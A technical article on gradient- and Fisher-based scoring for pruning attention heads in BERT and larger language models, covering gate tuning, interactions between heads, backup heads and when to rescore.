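The search treats heads as independent, but a second stage restores the cross terms between heads in the same layer. For two heads with gate gradients $a_1$ and $a_2$, the average of $(a_1+a_2)^2$ is $F_{11}+F_{22}+2F_{12}$. Removing both heads is therefore estimated to do more damage than the two separate removals combined if their gradients tend to have the same sign on the same texts.

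Suppose a layer has three heads with diagonal Fisher entries of 1, 1 and 1.2, and the search has set the number of heads to remove at two. The product of the gate gradients for heads 1 and 2 averages 0.9, and the products for the other pairs average zero.

| Heads removed | Diagonal only | With products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 | $1+1+2\times0.9=3.8$ |
| 1 and 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

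Heads 1 and 2 have the lowest pruning score of any pair if we use only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, but the highest by a wide margin once we include the products. If their product were −0.9, the score for removing both would be only 0.2.

There are too many filters to check every combination, so Kwon and colleagues improve the first solution by swapping. They take the removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and swap each for a kept head if that lowers the objective. In the example, swapping head 2 for head 3 lowers the objective from 3.8 to 2.2, and no further swap lowers it.

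Swapping keeps the number of heads removed from each layer fixed, so it can't repair a layer that has lost too many. It also ignores products between layers, and gradient products miss some interactions altogether, as the next section explains. Even this limited correction is uncommon, and *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that existing methods typically score every unit independently.

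### Tuning the gates that remain

In the last stage, the gates of the remaining heads and filters can take values other than 1. If two heads in a layer always produce the same output and the search removes one of them, setting the other's gate to 2 restores the layer's output exactly.

Real heads are never this similar, so Kwon and colleagues look for the closest match. For each layer, from first to last, they choose the gates that minimise the squared difference between the pruned and original models' residual streams after that layer. The layer's output is linear in its gates, so this is a linear least-squares problem. It requires no labels, and the resulting gates can be multiplied into the output matrices, so tuning doesn't slow the pruned model. To keep the solution stable, the method penalises large changes to the gates. If any gate still falls outside −10 to 10, the method discards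 that layer's solution and stops tuning.

The Fisher score estimates the damage before this repair, and the best heads to remove may be different after it. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this for whole layers in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluating about 53,000 pruned models and using a fitted linear map to replace the removed layers. Choosing the best layers to remove without repair, then repairing the model, gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) 5% to 33% higher than choosing the layers with the repair in place. Tuning a few gates is a weaker repair than fitting a whole matrix, so the effect for heads may be smaller.

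### Results on BERT

The 2022 results below are for BERT with 60% of its original computation, averaged over ten runs. Most scores are accuracies. The sentence-similarity score is a correlation, and the question-answering scores measure overlap with the correct answers.

| Task | Unpruned | After search | After rearranging | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, entailment | 84.53 | 81.21 | 81.81 | 82.51 |
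| QQP, duplicate questions | 91.00 | 89.99 | 90.08 | 90.35 |
| QNLI, answer in sentence | 91.41 | 88.38 | 88.77 | 90.06 |
| SST-2, sentiment | 93.57 | 92.13 | 92.09 | 92.49 |
| STS-B, sentence similarity | 88.90 | 87.10 | 87.68 | 88.00 |
| MRPC, paraphrase | 86.27 | 83.14 | 83.23 | 85.27 |
| SQuAD 1.1, question answering | 88.48 | 82.66 | 84.47 | 86.72 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with unanswerable questions | 76.82 | 71.12 | 72.38 | 75.26 |
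| Average | 87.62 | 84.47 | 85.06 | 86.33 |

The search lowers the average by 3.15 points. Rearranging the units to get a better set recovers 0.60 of these points, and tuning to repair the model recovers 1.27, about twice as much. Rearranging helps most on question answering and does not help on sentiment.

The whole process took 39 seconds on average for the first six tasks and 135 seconds for question answering. Tuning took most of that time. Earlier methods that retrain the model needed 5 to 33 hours on MNLI. With a loss of at most one point, the pruned models ran up to 1.56 times as fast as the original.

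Kwon and colleagues also tested two other scores in the same pipeline, one based on weight size and the other a gradient-based score from DynaBERT, an earlier method. The Fisher score did clearly better than both, with and without rearranging. But these experiments prune heads and filters together, so they don't show how well the score ranks heads alone.

The method loses much of its accuracy at higher compression. Park, Choi and Kang (2023), in *Accurate Retraining-free Pruning for Pretrained Encoder-based Language Models*, prune one layer at a time, repairing the model and recomputing the scores before pruning the next. With 80% of the computation removed, their models scored up to 58 points higher on SQuAD than those from the best earlier method without retraining. They attribute the earlier failures to errors that accumulate over several layers until tuning can't undo them.

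### Is the mean gradient zero on the pruning data?

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each task and scored the gates on examples from the same training set, so the mean gradient should be close to zero. *Closed-Form Fisher-Guided Compression-Rate Allocation for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this assumption "well-justified for fine-tuned BERT models". *SwiftPrune* (2025) extends it to large language models, arguing that engineers usually prune models that have already converged.

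That argument is weaker for a general model. Its training minimises the average loss over a huge mixture of texts, which need not minimise the loss on any one part of the mixture. If an engineer scores the heads on mathematics problems alone, some heads may have gradients that consistently point one way. Instruction tuning also moves the model away from the minimum for ordinary text.

Even a small mean gradient can matter, because the first-order term doesn't square it. Suppose a head's gate gradients have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean square is $0.3^2+0.1^2=0.1$, so the Fisher estimate of the rise in loss from removing the head is 0.05. The first-order term, which the Fisher estimate drops, is 0.1, twice as large. With a mean of +0.1, the Fisher estimate would be the same, but the two terms would sum to a predicted fall in loss of 0.05. A program that saves the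 per-text derivatives can easily compute both terms to check this.

The Fisher score can also be derived without assuming convergence, from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the changed model's. The gradient of this divergence is zero at the original model on any data, which rules it out for attribution patching but is useful here. Su and colleagues prove that the curvature of the divergence is the Fisher information, so half the mean squared gate gradient estimates how much removing the head changes the predictions. In the two-token example, the estimate and the true divergence are both 0.031. But the divergence increases whether the predictions get better or worse, so a head that makes predictions worse can still get a high score.

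This interpretation requires gradients of the log-probabilities of words drawn from the model's own predictions. Squaring the gradient of the divergence itself doesn't work, because that gradient is zero while the model is unchanged. Park and colleagues' formula squares it, so at first their ranking depends entirely on a second term, the size of each unit's output.

### When gradient products match the curvature

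Step 3 of the derivation replaces second derivatives with products of first derivatives. The two have the same average if the correct answers occur as often as the model predicts. Suppose a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.9 and "ran" a probability of 0.1, and opening a head's gate raises the logit of "sat" relative to "ran" at a constant rate of 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gate is −0.1 when the text continues with "sat" and 0.9 when it continues with "ran". The second derivative is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ in both cases.

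| How often "sat" is correct | Mean squared gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The squared gradient is far too small when the model is underconfident and far too large when it is overconfident. He, Zou and colleagues (2026) caution in *Less is MoE* that this bias can be considerable when a pretrained model is applied to a new set of examples.

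*Closed-Form Fisher-Guided Compression-Rate Allocation for Large Language Models* adds that the approximation holds when the training loss is small. The squared gradient and the curvature both approach zero as the loss shrinks, but their ratio moves further from 1. If the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.99 and "sat" is always correct, the squared gradient is 0.0001 and the curvature is 0.0099, about 99 times as large. This could affect BERT, which may be very confident on the examples it was fine-tuned on. As with the absolute score, the main effect is that confident predictions get too little weight in the average.

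Drawing the answers from the model's own predictions removes this bias. On LLaMA-2-7B, *F-WANDA* got 43.2% on MMLU this way, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the real next words. The simpler version therefore seems good enough for ordinary text.

If a text's loss is an average over $T$ predictions with independent gradients of mean zero, its squared gradient is about $1/T$ of the curvature. Multiplying the squared gradient by $T$ corrects this. This affects the ranking of heads only if the texts differ in length.

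### Uses on larger models

Recent methods often square the gradients of a head's weights instead of the gradient of its gate. He et al. did this for Qwen1.5-MoE, a 14-billion-parameter model. Removing the lowest-scoring 25% of heads lowered MMLU from 59.3% to 43.1% and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.9% to 2.7%. With 50% of heads removed, the model scored below 5% on every test. Removing half of the units inside its feed-forward experts lowered MMLU only to 50.3% and mathematics accuracy only to 35.0%.

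He and colleagues conclude that this model has practically no redundant heads at these levels of pruning. Their score may partly explain this result, since they didn't try another one for heads. A squared weight gradient measures sensitivity to a small change in the weight, but pruning sets the weight to zero, so the score should multiply the gradient by the weight before squaring, as *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* does. Adding squares over weights also ignores how the weights' effects combine. If two weights in a head's output matrix contribute +1 and −1 to the gate gradient, the head scores 0 by its gate and 2 by its weights.

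Weight-based scores can also depend mostly on one part of a head. *Optimal Hydra* (2026) sums squared gradients for the query, key and value matrices, and finds that the value matrix largely determines the score. This is probably because saturated attention shrinks the query and key gradients.

The score's usefulness also depends on when it is measured. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) used squared weight gradients to select heads while a transformer learned a series of classification tasks. Heads selected after the first task did 18.9 percentage points better on average than heads selected for their concentrated attention, though the gap ranged from 1.4 to 38.9 points over five runs. Scores measured later fit the most recent data too closely.

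The squared score has stronger support for whole layers. Su and colleagues multiply the gradient by the error that remains after repair, square the product, and sum the squares over token positions. In 19 of 22 comparisons, the block of layers with the lowest score was within 5% of the best possible block. Without squaring, the rankings were inconsistent between models.

*BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) adapts Kwon and colleagues' score to a milder intervention, limiting some heads in Qwen3 models to the most recent 1,024 tokens, which saves memory on long texts. Its version of the score multiplies the gradient by the attention weight and squares the product. The table shows how well Qwen3-14B finds facts hidden in long texts after this change, compared with a score of 99.6 for the unmodified model.

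| Heads restricted | Fisher score | Best of five other fixed rankings | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| 50% | 93.7 | 91.3 | 94.0 |
| 75% | 71.6 | 71.3 | 83.6 |
| 87.5% | 39.9 | 46.9 | 47.2 |

The direct search tries combinations of heads and measures the results on the same kind of hidden-fact puzzle used in the test. It also did better than the Fisher score on question answering over real documents, scoring 47.0 to 39.6 with half of the heads restricted. Ghaddar and colleagues argue that any fixed ranking has this weakness, because restricting some heads changes what the others do. The heads their search selected at 50% were often not among those it selected at higher levels.

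*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed ranking in another way. It puts gates on the heads and feed-forward units of a large language model, as Kwon and colleagues did, but optimises the gate values directly instead of scoring the gates once with their values set to 1.

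## Removing many heads together

Pruning methods usually estimate the damage from removing a set of heads by adding up the heads' individual scores. The actual damage can be much larger or smaller than this sum, even if every individual score is exact.

### Two interchangeable heads

Suppose two heads supply the same information and the model needs only one of them. With gates $g_1$ and $g_2$, let the loss on every text, apart from a constant, be

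$$L = 2(1-g_1)(1-g_2).$$

Both gates are 1 in the normal model, so the first head's gate gradient is $-2(1-g_2)=0$. The second head's is zero for the same reason, so the Fisher matrix is zero too. Removing either head alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 2.

The derivation by Kwon and colleagues starts from the full Hessian, which contains this interaction: $\partial^2L/\partial g_1\partial g_2=2$. When both gates drop to 0, the quadratic term is $\tfrac12(2+2)=2$, the exact increase in loss. Replacing the Hessian with Fisher information removes the interaction, so rearranging heads within a layer by their Fisher products would not prevent the removal of both heads. For heads alone, computing the full Hessian does not take much compute. One Hessian-vector product gives one row of the matrix, so BERT's 144 heads take 144 products, while ablating every pair takes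 10,296 forward passes.

Recomputing the gradient after removing the first head also reveals the problem. With $g_1=0$, the loss is $2(1-g_2)$ and the gradient for the second head's gate is −2, which correctly predicts that removing the second head will raise the loss by 2.

Rescoring also works for larger groups, where the Hessian fails. If any one of three heads is enough, the loss is $2(1-g_1)(1-g_2)(1-g_3)$. All its second derivatives are zero in the normal model, and removing any two heads leaves the loss at zero. Rescoring after those two removals, though, gives a gradient of −2 for the last head's gate.

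But a gradient recomputed after a removal can still miss a backup head. The two-head loss above would fall if one gate rose slightly above 1 and the other dropped slightly below it, so it can't be the average loss of a model at a minimum. Squaring both brackets, to give $2(1-g_1)^2(1-g_2)^2$, removes that problem. The Hessian is then zero in the normal model, and the second head's gradient stays zero after the first head is removed. Removing the second head as well raises the loss by 2, which can be found only from the curvature with respect to its gate or by an exact ablation.

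### When one removal makes another free

The opposite happens when two heads work in sequence. For example, one head might detect which name occurs twice, and a later head might use this to copy the other name. If the model needs both, the loss is $2(1-g_1g_2)$, and removing either head makes the other useless.

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gate gradient of each head | 0 | −2 |
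| Sum of the two single-removal costs | 0 | 4 |
| True cost of removing both | 2 | 2 |
| Estimate from the gradient and full Hessian | 2 | 2 |
| Second head's gradient after the first removal | −2 | 0 |

A method that never rescores may therefore keep a head that no longer does anything.

Even with rescoring, the first choice can affect how many heads can be removed. Suppose head A does alone what B and C do together, so the loss is $2(1-g_A)(1-g_Bg_C)$. With all three heads present, their gate gradients are all zero, so the scores can't be used to choose which to remove first. If a program removes A first, it can't then remove B or C without raising the loss by 2. If it removes B first, C becomes useless, so it can remove both B and C without raising the loss.

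### Backup heads in language models

Real models contain interchangeable heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the John and Mary task. Three "name mover" heads normally copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads take over only when the researchers ablate these three.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these backups work. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

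A pruning method that scores heads only once can easily underestimate both the name movers and their backups. The backups look unimportant because they contribute little until the name movers are removed, and the name movers look less important than they are because the backups would compensate for their loss.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer substantially increased the contribution of a later one and left most other attention layers almost unchanged. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for a model to develop backups.

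In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models of several sizes and families compensated for the removal of individual heads on ordinary text, especially heads in later layers. The compensation was incomplete, so removing a head usually still had a small effect.

Some of this compensation comes from heads that oppose the correct answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied heads that lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have copied. When the name movers are removed, these heads suppress less, which makes up for part of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such heads already oppose the correct answer in the intact model, and that this opposition explains the apparent self-repair by seven heads on the John and Mary task.

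Once pruning removes the name movers, the model depends on their backups but may no longer need the suppression heads.

### Compensation in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of compensation on the same task. They removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the correct name. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and feed-forward layers, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and the rest from the final rescaling step.

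They then removed similar amounts of direct contribution from Pythia models of different sizes. For the last column of the table, they also held the selected backup and suppression heads at their normal outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop without these heads' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
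| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The smallest model compensates completely, and its logit difference rises slightly, while the largest loses more than two-thirds of the removed contribution. Testing a pruning method only on the small model could therefore lead an engineer to overestimate how well it works on the large one.

Compensation also continued when Gupta and colleagues removed half of all heads. For sets chosen to include many of the ten most important heads, compensation shrank as models grew. More typical random sets showed no steady trend. The researchers never removed suppression heads, so a real pruning method could produce different results.

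### Finding a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup head and a useless head can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so no score based only on these quantities can distinguish them.

Their own method ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads. A head's score is how much the size of its effect grows from the first ablation to the second. The change in effect equals the sum of the candidate's interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more heads. The method takes two forward passes per candidate on each prompt.

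They tested how well different scores find the eight known backups among the 141 heads left after removing the name movers. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Measured in | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact model | 0.650 |
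| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Gradient score | Model without name movers | 0.767 |
| Growth in exact effect | Both | 0.941 |

Recomputing the gradient after the removal helps, but comparing the two states helps much more. The comparison does not require exact ablation, since a gradient-based version reached 0.938.

The 0.767 understates how good the recomputed gradient is for pruning. The test measures how well a score finds heads that have become more important, whereas pruning has to keep every head that is important now. A head that matters equally before and after the removal has a growth score of zero but should still stay in the model.

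The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four types of head, the growth score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head compensated.

### Scoring once, in batches or after every removal

An engineer can score all the heads once and remove the lowest-scoring ones together, remove them in batches and rescore between batches, or rescore after every removal. The table compares the computation each method needs to remove half of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring them on 100 texts. As before, a backward pass counts as two forward passes. The figures don't account for the time saved as the model shrinks.

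| Procedure | Gate gradients, forward passes | Exact single ablations, forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Score once | 300 | 102,400 |
| Rescore before each of five batches | 1,500 | about 410,000 |
| Rescore before every removal | 153,600 | about 39 million |

Gradients make it practical to rescore heads often. At the speed measured on Qwen3-8B, rescoring before every removal would take about 22 minutes with gradients, compared with four days with exact ablations.

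Removing heads in batches and rescoring after each batch is a compromise, but it offers little protection against removing both heads of an interchangeable pair. Both score close to zero, so they are likely to be in the same batch, and rescoring happens only after both are gone. To catch this, the engineer can measure the loss after each batch and, if it has risen much more than the scores predicted, restore the heads and remove fewer at a time.

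The decision to stop removing heads should also be based on measured performance. A limit on the sum of the removed heads' scores would fail in the interchangeable example, where the sum stays at zero while the loss rises by 2. Measuring the loss takes one forward pass per text, which is less computation than new scores require. The texts should be different from those used for scoring, because the measured loss could otherwise be too low.

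Performance can recover after it first drops, so the first drop is not always the right place to stop. In the tests described next, removing more heads from RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, sometimes raised its accuracy again. If the model doesn't need to be a fixed size, the engineer can prune past the first drop and then choose among the saved models.

### *Greedy-Gnorm* and the value of rescoring

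*Greedy-Gnorm* removes one head at a time and rescores the remaining heads after each removal. It computes each head's score from the gradients of the size of the model's output with respect to the head's query, key and value matrices, rather than from the gate gradient. It averages the length of each of the three gradients over texts, then multiplies the three averages.

The algorithm can continue until no heads are left, or stop when accuracy starts to fall sharply. The table shows the reported pruned models, with the numbers of heads calculated from the reported parameter counts.

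| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| ALBERT, entailment | 3 of 12 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa, tweet sentiment | 245 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, language identification | 105 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |

ALBERT uses the same 12 heads in every layer, so removing one affects the whole model.

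The method preserved accuracy better than ranking heads once by attention entropy, and generally better than removing them at random. Removing heads in the reverse order made accuracy collapse quickly, so the score identifies important heads.

These comparisons do not show how much rescoring contributes, because the entropy ranking not only stays fixed but also uses no gradients. A fair test would compare the same gradient score with and without rescoring. *Greedy-Gnorm* shows that removing one head changes the gradients of others, but gradients can change without changing the heads' ranking.

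The score can also be near zero for an important head if its attention is saturated, because saturation shrinks the query and key gradients, which are factors in the score. Recomputing the score would not help if the attention stays saturated. The gate gradient avoids this problem.

### A bound on the joint loss

To first order, the sum of the scores $I_h$ limits the damage from removing a set of heads $S$. The full limit that Choi and colleagues derive adds a quadratic term:

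$$\Delta L \le \sum_{h\in S} I_h + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{h\in S}\lVert r_h\rVert^2.$$

Here $\lVert r_h\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of the head's output before the output matrix, and $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, including directions in which several heads change together. The limit holds strictly only if $\beta$ is at least as large as the curvature at every point on the path from the normal model to the pruned one.

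Choi and colleagues argue that the quadratic term is usually negligible. Their argument assumes that every head's score is at least some fixed multiple of the size of its output. But pruning removes the lowest-scoring heads first, and these are the most likely to violate this assumption.

The quadratic term takes over when

$$\sum_{h\in S} I_h < \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{h\in S}\lVert r_h\rVert^2.$$

For example, if a head has a score of 0.01 and an output of length 2, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the quadratic term is $0.025\times4=0.1$, ten times the score. In the example with two interchangeable heads, both scores are zero. If each head's output has length 1 and $\beta$ is 2, the quadratic term is $1\times(1+1)=2$, which equals the increase in loss from removing both heads.

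This limit is hard to estimate reliably for a real model. Choi and colleagues estimate $\beta$ by assuming that the output matrix turns the heads' outputs directly into logits, which ignores the curvature of all later layers. The limit is still a useful warning that a small gradient does not make it safe to remove a head with a large output.

Interactions between the removed heads could also explain the sudden drops in performance that they attribute to the loss of heads with concentrated attention.

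### Why gradient order beat single-ablation order

Michel and colleagues found that pruning heads in gradient order worked better than pruning them in single-ablation order, but did not explain why. Hao and colleagues later saw the same advantage on BERT. Interactions between heads do not fully explain it, because both methods measure each head with all the others in place. For example, both methods give a score of zero to each of two perfectly interchangeable heads.

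One plausible explanation is that the order of the source-sentence heads in the translation model was mostly chance, since most of them had no statistically significant effect when removed alone.

The methods also measured different things. The ablation order kept the sign of each effect, so it put heads whose removal seemed to improve the model first, while the gradient score ignored the sign. The gradient of the loss can also reflect a drop in confidence that leaves accuracy unchanged, so the gradient score may assign some importance to a partly redundant head.

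Normalising the gradient scores within each layer could have helped too, by making it less likely that a layer loses all its heads.

These explanations are all conjectures. To test them, a researcher could rank heads by the exact average absolute change in loss, normalise the scores in the same way, and compare the result with the gradient ranking. If the gradient's advantage disappeared, it would have come from the choice of metric and normalisation rather than from the gradient itself.

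### Pruning by exact masking

Sheth and colleagues instead used exact single-head ablations to preserve reasoning ability while pruning. They masked each head in turn on school mathematics, commonsense and science problems, and measured the rise in loss. They converted these rises into factors from 1 to 10, multiplied the size of each weight by its head's factor, and removed the weights with the smallest products. For feed-forward weights, they used the average factor of the heads in the same layer.

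The table compares this method with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. The model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 79.5% on mathematics and 81.1% on science before pruning.

| Weights removed | Mathematics, Wanda | Mathematics, masking | Science, Wanda | Science, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.5% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 74.2% |
| 20% | 72.1% | 65.4% | 43.9% | 70.8% |
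| 50% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 8.5% | 30.1% |

Masking did better on science at every level, but the mathematics results are mixed. Wanda's mathematics score was higher with 20% of the weights removed than with 10%. On Mistral-7B, the science score with masking rose from 34.2% with 10% of the weights removed to 52.6% with 50% removed. Scores that rise as more weights are removed suggest that the tests partly measure something other than lost reasoning ability. They may partly measure answer format, because they check only the final line of each response.

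Removing half of the Llama model's weights raised its perplexity on ordinary text to 428 with the masking method and 56 with Wanda. Sheth and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the masking method's crude treatment of the feed-forward weights, which has little to do with how well masking scores the heads.

These results do not contradict the 2019 finding, because Sheth and colleagues pruned individual weights instead of whole heads and did not compare masking with a gradient score. Their method could also have the same problem with backups, since it measures each head once, with all the others in place. Pruning individual weights may reduce the damage, because a low-scoring head can keep its largest weights and still partly work.

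They also tried removing whole heads using the same masking scores. Performance fell sharply once they mistakenly removed a few important heads. Interactions between heads could cause such mistakes even when the measurement of each head on its own is accurate, but the experiment did not test whether they did.
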